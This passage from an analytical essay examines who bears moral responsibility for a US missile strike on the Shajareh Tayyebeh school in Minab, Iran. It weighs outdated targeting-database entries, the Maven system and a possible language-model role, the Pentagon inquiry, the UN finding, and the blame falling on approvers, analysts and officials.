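It is even less clear whether a language model was involved. According to The New York Times, Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents, but The Decoder repeats the claim that Claude suggested targets on the first day. None of them reports that Claude suggested this target. If the military kept the Maven logs, they would presumably show whether a model was involved.

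### The inquiry and the UN's finding

An officer from outside Central Command led the Pentagon's inquiry and submitted findings to the command in April. Cohen reports that by early July the military had not ordered a standard third-stage intelligence review, and that only a handful of officers could see what the inquiry had learned. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that review, and that the delay arose because the failures went back years and involved many layers. The findings were still unpublished in late October.

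In a conclusion published on 17 September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It judged the failure to update the intelligence and verify the building to be reckless, not merely negligent, because the US knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. Gulf News reports that the White House and the State Department rejected the findings. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

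Just Security had earlier judged a war-crimes prosecution unlikely, partly because there was no evidence that anyone had specifically warned commanders about the building. CNN has since reported warnings, but they were about old data in general. Lawyers were still debating the case in November, when *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined whether the strike broke the law of war. Both the legal and moral questions involve recklessness, but the moral one can be considered before a court rules.

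### What the approvers could check

The approvers are the people who accepted the school, or a list that included it, as a target. Their number and seniority are not public. If Maven recommended the site, they could not see everything that produced the recommendation, but they only needed to know whether the building still belonged to the base. There were ways to find that out without using Maven or the DIA's entry.

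They had satellites but no patrol at the gate. Albergotti notes that an internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Just Security describes the conversion as plainly visible in the satellite images, whereas Albergotti thinks reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason for doubt unless they compared new images with old ones. This disagreement matters less than it might, because anyone can read a school's listing without training in satellite imagery.

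We can't settle the verdict on the approvers without knowing what was on their screens. If they could have asked for a current image and a search of public sources, they could have checked the one fact the decision depended on, and the opacity of any AI advice doesn't explain why they didn't. The verdict would be different if they saw only a long list of coordinates, with no dates and no way to open the files. Their staff could then have made the checks, and the approvers should have asked whether anyone had.

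### Whether it was reasonable to rely on the record

A record can be reliable overall but less reliable for old entries, as the invented figures for the clinic showed. Nobody has published the DIA's error rate for entries more than ten years old, but the military had good reason to expect mistakes among them. In 1999 the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map. According to The Decoder, American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, pointed out long-standing defects in the database in 2020.

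Some commentators cite Maven's accuracy. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. These figures have little bearing on the Minab strike, because the sky was clear that morning and the mistake was not about what was visible in a photograph.

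Hardwig's chain of trust seems to have ended here with an analyst who classed the building as military while it still was. The approvers relied on that classification after it had become outdated.

If they knew that the entry was this old and that nobody had confirmed it since, it was unreasonable to aim a missile based on it, even if it was useful for deciding where to look next. Relying on it was much more reasonable if an intelligence officer had told them that it had passed a recent review. The date attached to the entry could therefore change the verdict, and it may even have misled them. Several people had reviewed the building without correcting anything, and if the database displayed the date of the last review, the entry would have looked recent.

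### Whose omission left them ignorant

No public account suggests that anyone in the approval chain knew the building was a school. Whether not knowing would excuse them depends mostly on the warnings CNN reported.

If senior commanders read those warnings and approved the list anyway, they resemble the warned commander in the clinic case, because they knew that some entries were wrong and that they could not tell which. On Guerrero's principle, they are then to blame unless they reasonably believed that something morally important compelled them to approve it. They might say that the first strike had to be heavy because Iran would otherwise have hit back at American sailors and bases. That could justify striking the base's ships and missiles at once. It is a much weaker reason for including every old building around them, since the strike on a building with an uncertain record could have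 waited a day.

How much the approvers are to blame depends heavily on what the warnings said. A message that listed the Minab compound among the unverified sites would make their ignorance very hard to excuse. A standing notice that intelligence on Iran was often old would be more like the notices officers learn to ignore, though even that would have been a reason to sort the list by age. If the warnings reached only a few senior staff, the officers below them are like the commander who was unwarned but able to ask, and whether they are to blame depends on why they didn't ask.

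The UN mission wrote that "the US" was aware of a substantial risk. Even if that is true of the military as a body, it does not settle what any individual knew. If the knowledge was scattered, as it was in the clinic case, the people who approved the strike may all have been unaware of the risk.

Several earlier omissions also kept the approvers ignorant. The analyst's note stayed in an isolated tool, later reviewers left the entry unchanged, and officials tolerated databases that were not connected. It would be unfair to trace the approvers' blame to these omissions, because other people were responsible for them. The approvers' own benighting act, if they committed one, came later, when someone decided to go ahead before the analysts had finished updating the records. By then the harm was easy to foresee, because the people deciding knew which country they were about to bomb and that the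 targets came from old lists.

The missing fact here is who made that decision, and whether they had an honest estimate of how many entries remained unchecked.

### Whether there was time to refuse

The US probably had much more time at Minab than the clinic commander's twenty minutes. Albergotti's sources say that a base like this would have been a deliberate target, meaning one selected in advance, and that people would have reviewed it in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The US also chose the day the war began, so it largely set its own deadline.

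The number of targets was a more serious obstacle. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. If a proper look at each took ten minutes, one officer would need about 167 hours to check 1,000 targets, but twenty officers could finish in a little over eight. A senior commander could not have examined every target personally, but she could have assigned enough people to do it or postponed strikes on unexamined targets that could not move, such as the school building.

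If the approvers had a day or more and the authority to remove a target, they could have refused, and the pace of the campaign is a poor excuse. But they may have had only minutes if the tip about the Iranian commander arrived that morning and was the reason for hitting this particular building. Even then, the tip was about who was on the site and gave nobody a new reason to think the building was still part of the base.

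Officers may also have feared the consequences of raising doubts. Cohen recalls that about a year earlier the president had claimed that American strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the DIA concluded that they had not. The assessment outraged the White House, and the agency's director later lost his job. An intelligence officer could reasonably have learned from this that reporting unwelcome findings was dangerous. The episode does not show that anyone kept quiet about Minab, and such fear would excuse a junior analyst far more than a general who could remove a target from the list. If somebody asked for a delay and was refused, that person would be less to blame, and whoever refused would be more to blame.

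If there were three missiles, it matters whether anyone reassessed the target after the first impact. Just Security notes that nobody has established this. If the military had programmed all three in advance, no one had a chance to stop the second and third, and whoever planned the sequence has to explain why.

### Whether the procedure clears them

The approvers could say that the building was on an official list, that military lawyers had scrutinised the list, and that the army had approved the software. This defence can help them only if they followed the procedure. American doctrine, as Just Security describes it, requires current data and requires targeting officers to review all the available intelligence instead of simply accepting the code they inherit from a database. Under the doctrine, the targeting officers, the lawyers and the commander who approves share that duty. If they accepted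 the old code without examining it, they broke the procedure.

A separate, optional step called target vetting checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting process. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign.

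If the approvers skipped vetting, the approval of the list gives them almost no defence. If vetters examined the building, passed it and told the approvers so, the approvers have a good partial excuse, and perhaps a complete one if they had no other reason to doubt. What the vetters looked at would still matter, because checking the building against the same database would have added almost nothing. The lawyers in the Minab case could have been in that position, because lawyers who start from the DIA's classification cannot discover that it is wrong. Judging the approvers therefore requires the vetting record and a list of the sources the vetters used, both of which are missing.

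The approval of Maven counts for even less, because testers do not vouch for every record that people later add to a system. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### Who else shares the responsibility

Many people besides the approvers contributed, and the US official who spoke of failures going back years was probably right. What each of them has to answer for depends on facts that the Pentagon has not released:

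| Role | Shares the blame if | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst who wrote the 2019 note | The analyst knew that target developers would not see it and told nobody else | Proof that the analyst also reported it another way |
| Later reviewers of the site | They confirmed the entry without looking at anything except the entry | Proof that they asked for a correction and the database staff ignored them |
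| Officials in charge of the databases | They knew that findings in one tool did not reach the other and left it so | Proof that they asked for the money to fix it and did not get it |
| Leaders who cut the civilian-harm staff | The staff would probably have put the school on a no-strike list in time | Plans showing that nobody would have reached Minab before the war |
| Officers who configured Maven | They could have made it flag old data and did not | Logs showing that it did flag the entry and the approvers carried on |
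| Suppliers of the software | They knew it could present old entries as current and gave no warning | Logs showing that no AI output affected this target |

The row on configuration matters most for readers interested in AI. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that such platforms let planners choose which datasets to use and can flag the age of data and prompt further checks. If Maven ran on outdated data without displaying a warning, someone had probably left a safeguard unused. If it did display one, the approvers' conduct is much harder to defend.

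The leaders who made the cuts may be to blame even if the staff they removed would never have got to checking the Minab target. Those staff were there to find such errors, and removing them shortly before a war in which errors were likely risked civilian lives in general. Holding the leaders responsible for these particular deaths requires showing that the cuts made a difference at Minab, and the former branch chief's remark about the outdated list makes that harder to show.

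Crootof thinks it would be a mistake to blame the technology and instead faults the Pentagon's process for choosing targets. This is persuasive but incomplete, because particular people designed, funded or weakened that process. Thompson's complaint about the September 11 commission applies to any inquiry that stops at "outdated intelligence". If Levy and Savulescu are right, the faults of those people also don't reduce the approvers' blame.

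### What the military owes whoever is to blame

Whatever the verdicts, the families are entitled to an account of what happened, and the military has the material to give one. The AP notes that the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul and described its operations in less than a month. Eight months after the Minab strike, it had published nothing. Shalev quotes Central Command's chief as saying in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, but that falls well short of an account.

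Other commanders also needed to know what had gone wrong. Cohen's sources said the restricted interviews contained material that could have helped officers still launching strikes on Iran avoid similar mistakes. Unless the command passed the lesson on by some other route, it left those officers to rely on the same database without that knowledge, which would be a separate fault from the strike. The need to investigate further may justify withholding names or a final judgment, but it hardly justifies withholding the fact that database entries were old, which one source told CNN that officials knew "within days".

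### If a human analyst had recommended the school

If a human analyst had recommended the same building from the same database, which may be roughly what happened, the approvers would have had the same images available, the same warnings and the same amount of time. Almost every verdict on them would stay the same. Officers can make this kind of mistake without a machine. Crootof compares Minab with the strikes on an Afghan hospital in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and in Kabul in 2021, and argues that in both the operators read ambiguous information as confirmation of what they already believed.

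The approvers could have questioned an analyst, as the clinic commander could have questioned her captain, but they would have learned much the same from a date beside the entry.

The larger difference is speed. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A team of human analysts might have proposed far fewer for the first day, leaving reviewers time to examine each one. If Maven's output was the reason nobody examined the school properly, AI contributed to the deaths even though it did not originate the error. Most of the blame would lie with whoever demanded more targets than the staff could check. Establishing whether this happened would require the planning records, including the number of targets proposed and the number of people assigned to review them.

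If a language model turned the old database entry into a confidently worded, undated paragraph about an active naval facility, it made things worse by giving the approvers a more convincing reason to strike than the bare code did. They would then have a slightly better excuse than if they had read the code themselves, provided nobody had told them how such summaries go wrong and they had not seen the warnings about old data.

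The same technology might also have prevented the strike. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in much more information than the human-led process did. This claim is too optimistic for a model that reads only the target database, but more plausible for one that searches public sources for every address on the list. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts now want an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. If the military already had a tool that could do this and nobody ran it on the list, the approvers and planners would have to explain why they used AI to find more targets but not to check the ones they had.
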